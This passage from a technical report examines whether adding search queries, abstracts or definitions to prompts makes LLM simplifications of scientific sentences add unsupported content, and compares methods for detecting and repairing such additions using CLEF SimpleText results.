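The simplest way to keep a query term from causing additions is to leave it out of the prompt, so that the model receives only the instruction and the source. A search engine or an editor can still use the query to choose the passages to rewrite, and the query can appear in a heading above the results.

A badly matched passage does less harm this way. If a search for "drones" returns the sentence about inspecting bridges, the reader gets an accurate but irrelevant rewrite they can skip, instead of a false one that looks like exactly what they wanted.

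Some extra inputs get into the prompt by accident. In a chat window, the prompt normally includes the earlier conversation, so the model receives the tenth passage along with the previous nine and their rewrites. Prompts that hold several texts at once, like the batches of ten in *THM@SimpleText 2025*, have the same problem. Length can be a problem too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests in which models did worse on longer prompts even when the added text was only blank space. A single query is too short for that to matter, but a long chat may be long enough. Starting a new session for each passage avoids both problems, though it means sending the instruction every time.

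### What the model loses

Some sentences are unclear without context. "PDA" can mean a personal digital assistant, but in medicine it often means patent ductus arteriosus, a heart defect in newborn babies. A model that receives only "The PDA group had fewer problems" has to guess the meaning or keep the abbreviation. The query "digital assistant" would probably show which meaning is intended, so it could prevent an error here.

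Pronouns cause a similar problem. Kocbek and Stiglic (2025) simplified medical abstracts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and in their guidelines they instruct the model to replace a pronoun if its meaning depends on the previous sentence. In their example, "It is influenced by genetics as well as lifestyle" follows a sentence about cardiovascular disease and should be rewritten to begin "Heart disease is influenced by". The model needs the previous sentence to identify that subject.

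When a source text is missing a detail, an editor can often add it to the text instead of giving the model a separate input. For example, the editor can spell out PDA as "personal digital assistant" if the document defines it that way, or replace "It" with "cardiovascular disease" if that is what the pronoun refers to. The model then has a clearer source, and whoever checks the rewrite can compare it with that same text.

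Another option is to use the whole abstract as the source and rewrite it all at once. This doesn't seem to hurt the standard scores. In the 2026 SimpleText track, only two systems had a higher SARI than Condrey's 47.4, and both were document-level systems, at 48.9 and 47.6. But a longer rewrite takes longer to check, and Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to summarise long texts instead of simplifying them.

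### Elsevier's GPT-3.5 runs

The most useful data on extra inputs come from the eight sentence-level runs that Capari and colleagues submitted for Elsevier in 2024. They varied the instruction and the examples, and in five runs they added the abstract that contained the sentence. One of those five also included a list of definitions, which GPT-3.5 had made in an earlier step by picking out the difficult terms in the abstract and giving a synonym or definition for each.

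In the table, length is relative to the source. The flagged column gives the number of outputs, out of about 4,796 per run, in which Ermakova and colleagues found an unmatched sentence.

| Instruction | Abstract | Examples | Additions proportion | Length | Grade level | SARI | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the sentence | No | 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 11.5 | 42.6 | 36 |
| Simplify for a general audience, keep the meaning | No | 0 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 11.7 | 43.1 | 32 |
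| Simplify the structure, replace jargon | No | 0 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 10.3 | 43.6 | 50 |
| Nine rules | Yes | 0 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 12.6 | 42.9 | 41 |
| Nine rules, after the examples | Yes | 5 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 12.6 | 42.5 | 49 |
| Nine rules, before the examples | Yes | 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 46 |
| Eight rules, after the examples | Yes | 3 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 12.5 | 42.6 | 43 |
| Eleven rules and a list of definitions | Yes | 0 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 12.7 | 42.9 | 46 |

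Capari and colleagues concluded that the extra context did not help. They suspect that it led the model to combine information from several sentences and write more complicated ones. All five runs with the abstract had higher grade levels than the three without it, which fits that explanation. The SARI scores were almost the same.

The runs are less informative about unsupported content. The additions proportion averages 0.35 both with the abstract and without it. The lowest proportion, 0.23, came from the barest prompt, but the highest, 0.45, also came from a prompt without the abstract, so the low score is weak evidence that models add less when they receive less. The prompt with the highest proportion also led to "drones" for "unmanned aerial vehicles", so many of the new words are probably harmless replacements for jargon. The organisers' check flagged 0.9% of outputs with the abstract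 and 0.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

A more basic flaw in the comparison is that every prompt with the abstract also had a list of at least eight rules, while no prompt without the abstract had such a list. The harder reading level could therefore come from the rules, the abstract or both. To separate their effects, the team would have had to add the abstract to a short prompt or remove it from a long one.

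The additions proportion is also a poor measure of the abstract's effect. One of the rules is to make the subject of the sentence clearer, for example by changing "intervention participants" to "those who received the CDSS suite". (CDSS usually stands for clinical decision support system.) A model can follow that rule only by taking the detail from the abstract. The additions proportion compares the rewrite with the original sentence alone, so it counts those words as new even if the abstract fully supports them.

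A few of the runs are similar enough to compare directly. Adding five examples to the prompt with nine rules changed the additions proportion only from 0.35 to 0.34, and the check flagged 49 outputs, up from 41. Capari and colleagues write that examples improved every score in their own tests, but their figures show a slightly lower SARI with examples in two of the three comparisons they name.

Two of the runs had three examples, but only one had a rule explaining that the abstract was included in case the model needed context. Both had an additions proportion of 0.35, so explaining the purpose of an input may not always matter. However, the runs also differed in the order of the rules and examples, and the purpose of an abstract is easier to guess than that of a bare query.

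The definitions seem to have had a small effect. With them, the model wrote roughly 36 new words for every 100 words of source, compared with 30 for the prompt with nine rules and no examples. The University of Zurich's comparable run with definitions produced about 130. Nobody counted how many of the new words in either run were wrong.

The Elsevier runs therefore give only limited support for removing extra inputs. They provide no evidence that the abstract helped and no good evidence that it did harm. None of the rewriting prompts contained the query, so the runs did not test the effect of removing it.

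### Repeated sentences and "no-context" runs

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* describes a pilot study in which adding text to the prompt improved the results, which seems at first to count against removing extra inputs. Six models summarised eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. The baseline prompt was the word "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. Other versions repeated one or two sentences from the abstract at the end, either key sentences chosen by software or random ones.

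The study scored each summary on six measures of its similarity to the abstract. The average was 0.545 for the baseline, 0.594 with one key sentence, and 0.632 with two. It was higher with random sentences, at 0.646 with one and 0.680 with two.

However, the random sentences all came from the same abstract, so they gave the model no new information, whereas a query can introduce a new subject. Copying also raises the scores, so a summary that repeats most of the abstract and adds one false conclusion can score higher than a short, accurate one, and no human judges checked for false conclusions. The study suggests that repeating part of the source may keep a model closer to it, which could be tried with rewriting, but it isn't evidence for supplying other material.

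Kocbek and Stiglic call some of their runs "no-context", meaning that they prompted the model as it was instead of training it further on SimpleText data. The label does not mean that they removed inputs from the prompt. Each sentence-level prompt contained a whole list of sentences, ten rules and four short examples.

GPT-4.1-mini, the middle-sized of the three models, had a SARI of 43.3 with the prompt alone and 42.8 after further training. The smallest model produced no usable sentence-level output after training. Kocbek and Stiglic did not compare prompts with and without an extra input, and none of their scores measures unsupported content.

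### Telling the model to ignore an input

Some research on story writing suggests that telling a model not to use the query is less reliable than removing it from the prompt. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. A model then had to match a secret word to one of two stories, where guessing would be right half the time. For five of the seven models tested, 64% to 79% of the matches were correct.

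The secret word never appeared in any story, but it influenced the setting and imagery. For example, a story written with the secret word "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Counting query words in rewrites could miss this kind of influence.

The effect depended on how much freedom the task gave the model, and rewriting gives much less than writing a story. Short jokes showed no sign of the secret word, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. In five-paragraph essays, only one of five models revealed it. A query that the model is told to ignore would therefore probably affect a close rewrite less than a story.

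When Holtzman and West gave the models a stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word, most of them wrote conspicuously about something else. In a rewrite, the same instruction could rule out a helpful plain word like "drones".

A stray detail about one subject can also affect what a model writes about another. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for output that reflects unrelated parts of the prompt. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether leakage requires a link between the two subjects. In one of its prompts, Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite food. The koalas still influenced the answers. A query taken from a newspaper story has a similarly loose connection to a sentence in a scientific abstract.

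Related text can help a model even when it does not contain the answer, which is evidence against removing all extra input. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1 units, which cuts the odds of that word to about a third if the other scores stay the same. A sentence that gave the answer raised the score by 4.8 units, and one about the capital of France raised it by 1.8.

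Kukreja and colleagues then changed the models' internal processing to undo the harm. One broad change restored 41% to 90% of the support that "Berlin" and other correct answers had lost, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence. A more selective change, to about ten of the model's components, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and kept most of the benefit. These experiments tested factual recall in fairly small models, and a user can't make such changes through a prompt. But removing all the extra text from a prompt involves much the same trade-off, so it makes sense to be selective there too.

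### When an input earns its place

An extra input is worth including if the model cannot understand the source without it and it comes from the same document. The surrounding abstract meets both conditions when a sentence contains an unexplained abbreviation or an unclear pronoun, but it is unnecessary when the sentence is already clear. Supplying the abstract only for unclear sentences takes more work than supplying it for all of them, but a checker then has to consult it only for those sentences.

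A query term rarely qualifies, because it comes from the person searching, not the researchers who wrote the text. The exception is a query term that clarifies an ambiguous word the document never explains, and even then an editor should confirm that the query and the document use the word in the same sense.

Definitions are worth including once someone has checked them. Examples serve a different purpose, since they show the model how to rewrite and not what to write about. Perstin and Färber (2026), in *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*, used software to pick examples for each prompt from a collection of simplified texts. This improved the simplifications with every model they tried, though by different amounts. The Elsevier examples helped little, possibly because, as the team points out, they were harder to read than the human references in the official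 test. An example is most likely to help if it resembles the rewrite the user wants and adds nothing that isn't in its source.

Removing query terms is a sensible default, although the evidence for it is limited. The rewrite loses little without them when the source is clear, and any query word that still appears must have come from the source or the model's training. Anyone with a reason to keep the query, such as tailoring each rewrite to a search, should test its effect.

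### A paired test

The test compares two rewrites of each passage, one with the query and one without it. Nobody needs special software to run it:

1. Choose 200 passages, with their queries, from the kind of text that the system will handle. Take only one from each document, because sentences from the same document may share the same problems.
2. Have the model rewrite each passage twice, in separate sessions. Include the query in one prompt and delete the whole query line, including its label, from the other.
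3. Shuffle the 400 rewrites and remove anything that shows which prompt produced them.
4. Have judges compare each rewrite with its source and record whether it contains any unsupported content.
5. Put the pairs back together and count the passages where the two verdicts differ.

The 2024 SimpleText collection would suit this test. Each record has a query, and 278 abstracts have human references, enough to take one sentence from each of 200. At two minutes per rewrite, one judge would need about 13 hours.

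Suppose the judges find unsupported content in 30 of the rewrites made with the query and 18 of those made without it. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | Unsupported content without the query | None without the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content with the query | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| None with the query | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

For 172 passages, the verdict is the same with and without the query, so they don't help show whether the query made rewrites better or worse. In 20 of the other 28, only the rewrite with the query has unsupported content, and in the remaining 8, only the rewrite without it does. If the query had no effect, the unsupported content in each of these 28 passages would be equally likely to appear in either rewrite.

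The exact McNemar test calculates how often 28 coin tosses would give a split of 20 to 8 or one even more uneven, in either direction. With C(28, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from 28:

p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ = 2 × 4,791,323 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.036

In a spreadsheet, the formula =2*BINOM.DIST(8,28,0.5,TRUE) gives about 0.036, so a query with no effect would still produce a split this uneven in about 3.6% of such tests. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so it is reasonable evidence that the query increased unsupported content. The estimated increase is 6 percentage points (from 9% to 15%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the real effect could be trivial or large.

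Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it compares rewrites of the same passage. An ordinary chi-squared test that treated the two sets of rewrites as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.065 for the same totals.

A test of 200 passages can still miss a real effect. If the true rates were those in the example, the result would fail to reach the 5% threshold roughly four times in ten. A miss is more likely with a model that rarely adds anything, because at least six passages have to differ in the same direction before the p-value can fall below 0.05. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with reasonable confidence would take about 800 passages.

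#### Fixed settings

The two prompts should differ only in the query, with the same model version, instruction, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). The query's position also matters. When Holtzman and West moved the secret word from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message, it became easier to detect in stories from all five models compared. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct matches rose from 78% to 94%.

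It is best to run both versions on the same day, in mixed order, because a provider may update a model with little notice. The result applies only to the model that produced it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions and found almost no correlation between the questions on which this affected one model and those on which it affected another.

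#### Blind judging

Judges who expect the query to cause errors may look harder for them when they know it was in the prompt. They should see only the source and one rewrite at a time, and should not know which input is being tested. Blinding can't be perfect, because a sentence about drones in a rewrite about bridges strongly suggests that the query was in the prompt. Having two people judge every rewrite separately, with a third to settle disagreements, gives some protection against this bias and shows how consistently they apply the rule.

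When a person or a model compares both rewrites side by side, the order can influence the verdict. Holtzman and West found a substantial order bias in several models and cancelled it by presenting every pair in both orders.

People should make the final decision, because automatic scores may miss unsupported content. A pilot study in *PlainQAFact* (2025) found that existing automatic measures of factual consistency were not sensitive enough to judge added information in plain-language medical summaries.

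A query is never part of the source. But if the extra input is the abstract, the judges should compare both rewrites with the whole abstract, or they will count correct details from it as errors. They can also note unexplained abbreviations and wrong guesses about what pronouns refer to, so that the test measures the problems that removal causes as well as those it prevents.

#### Repeated samples

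A model can produce different rewrites from the same prompt, which is one reason 8 passages in the example had unsupported content only when the query was left out. Zhang and colleagues show that overall accuracy can change little even when accuracy on individual questions changes much more. With the made-up words in the prompt, Mistral Large 3's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell by only 1.8 percentage points overall, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 9.6 points, after a correction for random variation.

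To make that correction, they drew 20 answers to each question with the made-up words and 20 without. They then resampled the second set to estimate how much difference would appear by chance. For rewriting, a simpler check is to run the prompt without the query twice. If those two runs disagree on 25 passages, most of the 28 disagreements in the main test are probably random as well. That wouldn't invalidate the result, because random disagreements should split about evenly, but any single passage would be weak evidence.

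Generating three to five rewrites per passage in each condition would give a steadier result but require proportionally more judging. Because the extra rewrites do not count as extra passages, entering 600 pairs in the McNemar test for only 200 passages would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Instead, the analyst can calculate the share of rewrites with unsupported content for each passage, with and without the query, and compare the 200 pairs of shares with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* used this test for its paired scores.

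A third version of the prompt can help explain a difference. It could keep the query but state its purpose, and if the additions then disappear, the service can keep the query. It could instead use a query from an unrelated record, to test whether a poor match leads to more additions. Each new comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the analyst should correct for the number of tests. With two comparisons, the simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.025 for each, and the 0.036 in the example would no longer be significant.

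## Checking and repairing the rewrite

Even a careful prompt lets some unsupported content through, so anyone who publishes rewrites needs a way to find it afterwards. Checks range from a few lines of code to a second language model. Running the fast ones first makes sense because they remove the obvious faults and leave fewer sentences for slower checks and human readers.

### Stripping leaked chatter

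The easiest check is to separate the rewrite from everything else in the output. Largey, Wu and Mansouri (2025) did this with a marker word in *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText*. They had further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to simplify medical abstracts, but it kept repeating the instructions and the source before its answer. In the third version, they told it to begin the answer with "Simplification:" and used a short program to delete everything before that word. They had trained an early Llama model without the marker and did not submit its output because it contained so much stray text.

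A marker at the start of the rewrite lets a program remove a comment before it, but not one at the end. Asking for the rewrite in a named field of structured data, such as JSON, lets the program remove both. Neither method can catch an invented finding inside the rewrite, because the program doesn't check what the text means.

### Matching sentences to the source

The next step is to align the words of each output sentence with the source and flag any sentence that has no match, as the SimpleText organisers did. This works well for an added sentence on a new subject, but it misses small additions and unsupported claims built from the source's own words. It also flags faithful rewrites that share few words with the source.

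Combining several measures of similarity helps a little. Largey and colleagues compared each output sentence with every sentence in the abstract, using measures based on matching words, synonyms or similar meanings. They kept the highest score on each measure and gave these scores to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. But a high similarity score doesn't mean the source supports the sentence. For example, "The drug helped older adults" is very similar to "The drug helped adults", but the two sentences make different claims.

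### Entailment models

An entailment model is a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, so it should reject "older adults" even though only one word is new.

Gogoulou and colleagues gave models 119 English sentences, each with two paraphrases, and had them pick the paraphrase with unsupported content. A small entailment model had an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, with recall, the share of bad items that are flagged.) Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, scored between 0.69 and 0.94 depending on the prompt. It did worst when the prompt used the word "hallucination" without defining it, and best when asked which paraphrase "supports" the source.

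Checking a real rewrite is harder than this test. One of the two paraphrases was always bad, so the model only had to rank them. A user normally has a single rewrite and must choose a cut-off score. The researchers also made most of the errors by hand, for example by changing a number or adding a negation, and these are probably more clear-cut than a model's own mistakes.

Splitting a long source into passages can also cause errors. For the 2025 track, a Georgia Tech team called DS@GT split each abstract into overlapping 100-word passages and kept the highest entailment score (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*). A sentence that correctly combines facts from the beginning and end of an abstract could fail this check, because no single passage supports all of it. A source of one or two sentences doesn't need to be split.

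### Trained classifiers

Largey and colleagues trained a classifier on 90% of the track's labelled sentences and used the other 10% to choose the best version. The classifier was a cross-encoder, which processes the abstract and the output sentence together and can therefore compare them directly.

DS@GT trained a classifier based on BERT, an older and smaller language model, on the output sentences alone. Such a classifier can learn to recognize leaked chatter and broken sentences, but it cannot learn whether the source supports a claim. For example, the sentence "The results were inconclusive" may be faithful to one abstract but invented in a rewrite of another. Detection without the source, which the track calls post-hoc detection, therefore has to rely on surface clues.

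### A language model as judge

The most expensive automatic check is to give a large language model the source and the rewrite and ask it to judge the rewrite. This requires no training data, and the model can explain its answer. In *UBOnlp Report at the SimpleText lab of CLEF 2025*, Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer "True" if a text contained hallucinations and "False" if it did not. DS@GT had Llama 3.3 70B score each sentence from 0 to 1 on spuriousness, over-generalisation, contradiction and vagueness.

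Gogoulou and colleagues found that a judge's answers can change with the wording of the question. A judge may also accept a true addition because it learned the fact in training. For example, it might accept the added statement that haloperidol is "a medication used for mental health conditions". The prompt should therefore specify that a claim needs support from the source, even if it is true.

### The CLEF 2025 scores

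The 2025 track compared all these methods on 3,379 test sentences for detection with the source and 3,336 for detection without it. The organisers assigned the spurious labels using their 10% rule for unmatched tokens. The table shows selected results from the overview by Vendeville and colleagues. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

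| Method | Source supplied | Accuracy | Spurious sentences caught | Clean sentences accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | Yes | 0.98 | 99% | 91% | 0.95 |
| Rules that look for copying | Yes | 0.96 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 0.98 |
| Random forest on similarity scores | Yes | 0.95 | 100% | 54% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Yes | 0.74 | 76% | 60% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Yes | 0.70 | 71% | 67% | 0.69 |
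| Entailment model | Yes | 0.35 | 31% | 75% | 0.53 |
| Formatting rules | No | 0.91 | 100% | 11% | 0.55 |
| BERT classifier | No | 0.91 | 97% | 31% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression on word features | No | 0.77 | 79% | 61% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o as judge | No | 0.27 | 21% | 83% | 0.52 |

The overview does not report the share of clean sentences accepted, but the other figures give an approximate value. Because the teams submitted yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of spurious sentences caught and the share of clean sentences accepted. The cross-encoder caught 99% of spurious sentences and had an AUROC of 0.95, so it accepted about 91% of clean ones.

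#### Why accuracy misleads

Without the source, the best accuracy was 0.91. But 3,006 of the 3,336 sentences (90%) were labelled spurious, so a program that gave every sentence that label would have an accuracy of 0.90, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 score of 0.95.

*SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025* (Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the runs with an accuracy of 0.91. The run used a few formatting rules that accepted certain one-word sentences, nearly all of them a lone full stop, and called everything else spurious. About 36 such fragments account for its small advantage over a program that calls every sentence spurious without reading it. Its AUROC was only 0.55 because it accepted just 11% of the clean sentences. No method that worked without the source had an AUROC above 0.70.

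The weakness would matter much more in ordinary use, where most rewrites are sound. If 20 of 1,000 rewrites contained an invented claim and the BERT classifier performed as it did in the test, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag about 676 of the 980 sound ones. Someone would have to read about 695 rewrites to find those 19, and the classifier's accuracy would be 32%.

The logistic regression and DS@GT's judge both reached the AUROC of 0.70, but DS@GT's run does not count as detection without a source. DS@GT had searched the collection of source abstracts for the five passages most similar to each sentence and given these to the judge. This is a sensible approach for a user who has lost track of which source belongs to which rewrite.

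Collado-Montañez and colleagues tried to make up for the missing source by having Llama 3.1 8B invent a context for each sentence and comparing the two. A context generated from a sentence cannot serve as evidence for it, and these contexts often repeated the sentence word for word. The rules then accepted the sentence as a copy, and accuracy fell to between 0.29 and 0.37.

#### What labels based on overlap teach a detector

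The much higher scores with the source mainly reflect how well a method detects copying. Collado-Montañez and colleagues found that, of the 1,399 clean sentences in the training data, 244 were just a full stop and 790 were exact or nearly exact copies of a sentence in the abstract. Together these make up 74% of the clean sentences.

Formatting was also linked to the spurious label, as all 1,241 sentences that ended in two spaces were labeled spurious. One of them, about cryptocurrency adoption, breaks off after "practical implications in an e-". The sentence is incomplete, but the two trailing spaces don't show that a model invented anything.

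The team turned these patterns into rules that label full stops and near-copies as clean and everything else as spurious. The rules don't analyze meaning, yet they achieved an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the cross-encoder. When the team let Llama 3.1 8B accept further sentences if it was at least 95% confident, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.81.

The cross-encoder probably learned something similar to the rules. Largey and colleagues give a training example where, according to the abstract, existing measures have not captured "instantaneous fairness". The output "Fairness is not ensured" is correctly labelled spurious, because a gap in the measures does not imply a lack of fairness. But "Earlier measures did not show whether things were fair at a given moment", which is accurate, would get the same label because its wording differs from the abstract's. A detector trained on such labels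 will tend to reject good simplifications, and a system that relies on it will learn to copy the abstract's wording.

The labels may also make methods that examine meaning look worse than they are. If an entailment model accepts a faithful rewording that was labelled spurious, the scoring counts it as a miss. Without the source, the model flagged only 21% of the spurious sentences, and the paper reporting the GPT-4o runs concluded that it was too conservative. Some of the sentences it passed were surely harmless, but nobody counted how many.

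Problems with the labels do not explain every error. When given the source, GPT-4o flagged about a third of the clean sentences and Llama 3.3 70B flagged about 40%, even though most clean sentences were near-copies. Stray full stops could account for some of these flags. In another run, Largey and colleagues took a majority vote of three small models and got an accuracy of 0.10, which means the vote caught essentially no spurious sentences. They conclude that the models struggled with the task, but a fault in how the software read the answers could produce the same result.

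All these judges date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. A fair test would need labels from people who had compared each claim with its source.

### Naming the type of error

The track did use human labels for a related task, in which systems had to identify which of the 14 error classes applied to a rewrite. Systems recognised error-free rewrites fairly well. DS@GT combined a trained classifier with Llama and got an F1 score of 0.76 on this, compared with about 0.47 for labelling every rewrite error-free.

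The best F1 scores for identifying the type of error were low, even though the scoring only required the right group of classes. They were 0.32 for fluency, 0.47 for alignment, 0.30 for information and 0.37 for simplification. The information group, which scored lowest, consists of factuality hallucinations, faithfulness hallucinations and topic shifts, and so includes some of the errors most relevant to this report.

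The training data may partly explain the detectors' poor results. The organisers made 42,392 training examples by using programs and language models to insert a chosen type of error into sound simplifications, but they tested the detectors on real mistakes. The human labels for the information group were also inconsistent, which limits how closely any detector can match them.

Vendeville and colleagues suggest letting software set aside the rewrites that look error-free and having people judge a sample of the rest. This saves work, but nobody would see the errors that the software missed. Also reading a small random sample of the rewrites it set aside would show how often the software misses errors.

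### Reading the model's internals

Some newer detectors examine what happens inside a model while it processes text. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, describes a detector that measures the probability of each chosen token at every layer of the model, and how much of the model's attention goes to the source and how much to the text it has just written. The detector averages these measurements over the output and passes them to a simple classifier.

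This is fast and doesn't require a second large model, but the user needs access to a model's internal values, which ordinary chat services don't provide. The model being measured can be different from the one that wrote the text. Lakara and colleagues report reasonable results using models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters to check the output of much larger ones.

They also trained small models to prefer a faithful summary over a version with false content inserted. Faithfulness, on a scale up to 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for one with 7 billion. Lightly altered summaries were more useful for training than heavily altered ones, perhaps because a model can reject the latter for their style alone. All of this work was on summaries, so the results may not carry over to rewrites of a single sentence.

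### Deleting unmatched sentences

The simplest way to repair unsupported content is to delete it. Bakker, Yüksel and Kamps (2024), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Track*, did this with a simplifier based on GPT-2, an early language model that often kept generating text after it had covered the source. Their program aligned each output with its source and removed any output sentence that had no match.

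The filter reduced the number of inputs with an unmatched sentence from 1,390 of 4,797 (29%) to 3. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the filter deletes what the check counts. Still, the filter removed a lot of text, shortening the outputs from 1.30 times the length of their sources to 1.02. SARI barely changed, rising from 29.73 to 29.91, while BLEU rose from 13.1 to 15.1.

The filter can only keep or delete whole sentences, so it cannot remove unsupported content from within one. One abstract describes a way to find experts who can identify misinformation. After one source sentence, the model added, "It is difficult to separate fact from fiction when talking about social media." The filter can delete that sentence without losing anything from the source. In another sentence, the model replaced the experts' assessments with "relevant data". Most of that sentence matches the source,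 so the filter would keep it, and deleting it would also remove correct information.

The filter reduced the proportion of additions from 0.29 to 0.17, so a good deal of new wording remained. Much of it is harmless, such as "gather" for "collect", but the filter cannot distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones.

Deleting unmatched sentences also works better for some models than for others. The GPT-2 model stayed close to its sources, so a sentence with no match in the source was usually an extra one. In the Zurich runs for a 5-year-old reader, the organisers' check flagged 54% of the outputs, most of which were a single sentence. A similar filter would have left many of those outputs empty. A system that uses such a filter should print the original sentence when nothing remains.

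### Grounded prompts and repeated attempts

In 2025 the organisers invited teams to submit pairs of runs, one ordinary and one "grounded", meaning made with precautions against unsupported content. Two teams did so. Each table cell shows the ordinary run first and the grounded run second. The counts of extra sentences at the end of an output cover the whole test set, and the other figures cover 37 abstracts.

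| Grounded system | Additions proportion | Outputs with an extra sentence | Length | Grade level | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIRLab, prompt only | 0.09 → 0.13 | 394 → 17 of 9,160 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 11.4 → 11.0 | 31.3 → 43.6 |
| AIIRLab, prompt and retries | 0.09 → 0.13 | 394 → 15 of 9,160 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 11.4 → 11.2 | 31.3 → 43.2 |
| DS@GT, whole abstracts | 0.31 → 0.23 | 538 → 504 of 666 | 0.59 → 0.76 | 9.6 → 12.7 | 40.3 → 41.3 |
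| DS@GT, single sentences | 0.18 → 0.18 | 206 → 477 of 9,160 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 7.8 → 12.9 | 42.3 → 37.3 |

For AIIRLab's first grounded run, Largey and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentence and its paragraph, and told it that the rewrite "must be grounded in the paragraph". In the second run, the cross-encoder checked each rewrite. If it classified a rewrite as spurious, the system sent that rewrite back to Llama with a note that it was not grounded, up to five times.

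Extra sentences almost disappeared, but the other measure of added content, the additions proportion, rose from 0.09 to 0.13. It also rose slightly on a larger set of 217 abstracts, from 0.10 to 0.12 without retries and 0.11 with them. The ordinary run had mostly copied its sources and occasionally added a sentence. The grounded runs reworded and cut much more, so they had more new words even without the extra sentences. A higher additions proportion is therefore compatible with less invented content.

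The improvement may not come from the instruction, because the ordinary run also used a different version of Llama, which the team had trained further, and did not receive the paragraph. In the team's later tests, a Llama model without that extra training scored a sentence-level SARI of 42.1 with no grounding, so the extra training may explain most of the difference in SARI.

The retries seem to have made little difference, since the two grounded runs are nearly identical on every measure. Few extra sentences were left to remove, and a cross-encoder trained to recognise copying is poor at identifying which rewordings need another attempt.

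### A revising pass

*LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* describes DS@GT's two-stage systems, in which the model first planned how to treat a sentence, or summarised an abstract, and then wrote the simplification. For the grounded runs, the team added a third stage in which Llama 3.3 70B compared the simplification with the source and corrected anything inaccurate or unrelated. It was instructed to return the text unchanged if nothing needed correcting.

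The proportion of additions fell from 0.31 to 0.23 for whole abstracts and from 0.24 to 0.19 on the 217 abstracts. In the paired figures, only DS@GT's whole-abstract runs fit Vendeville and colleagues' statement that the runs without precautions had the most additions. But in those runs the outputs also became longer and about three school grades harder, which suggests that the model replaced plain words with the source's terms. It may also have removed some invented claims, but nobody checked.

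The pass clearly harmed the single-sentence rewrites, which nearly doubled in length, became five grades harder to read and lost 5 points of SARI. On the 217 abstracts, the additions proportion rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The number of outputs with an extra sentence rose from 206 to 477.

The revising prompt probably explains much of this. It included an instruction to be consistent with the source but none to keep the text simple or short, so the model could easily comply by restoring the original wording. The model may also have put back sentences that the planning stage had deleted or merged.

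A narrower prompt that tells the model to remove or correct only the claims the source does not support, leave every other word alone and add nothing would probably work better. Asking for a list of the changes would let an editor review them quickly. The revised text needs the same checks as the first version, because the language model revising it can also add unsupported claims. If a rewrite still fails, publishing the original sentence is safer than continuing to ask for new versions.
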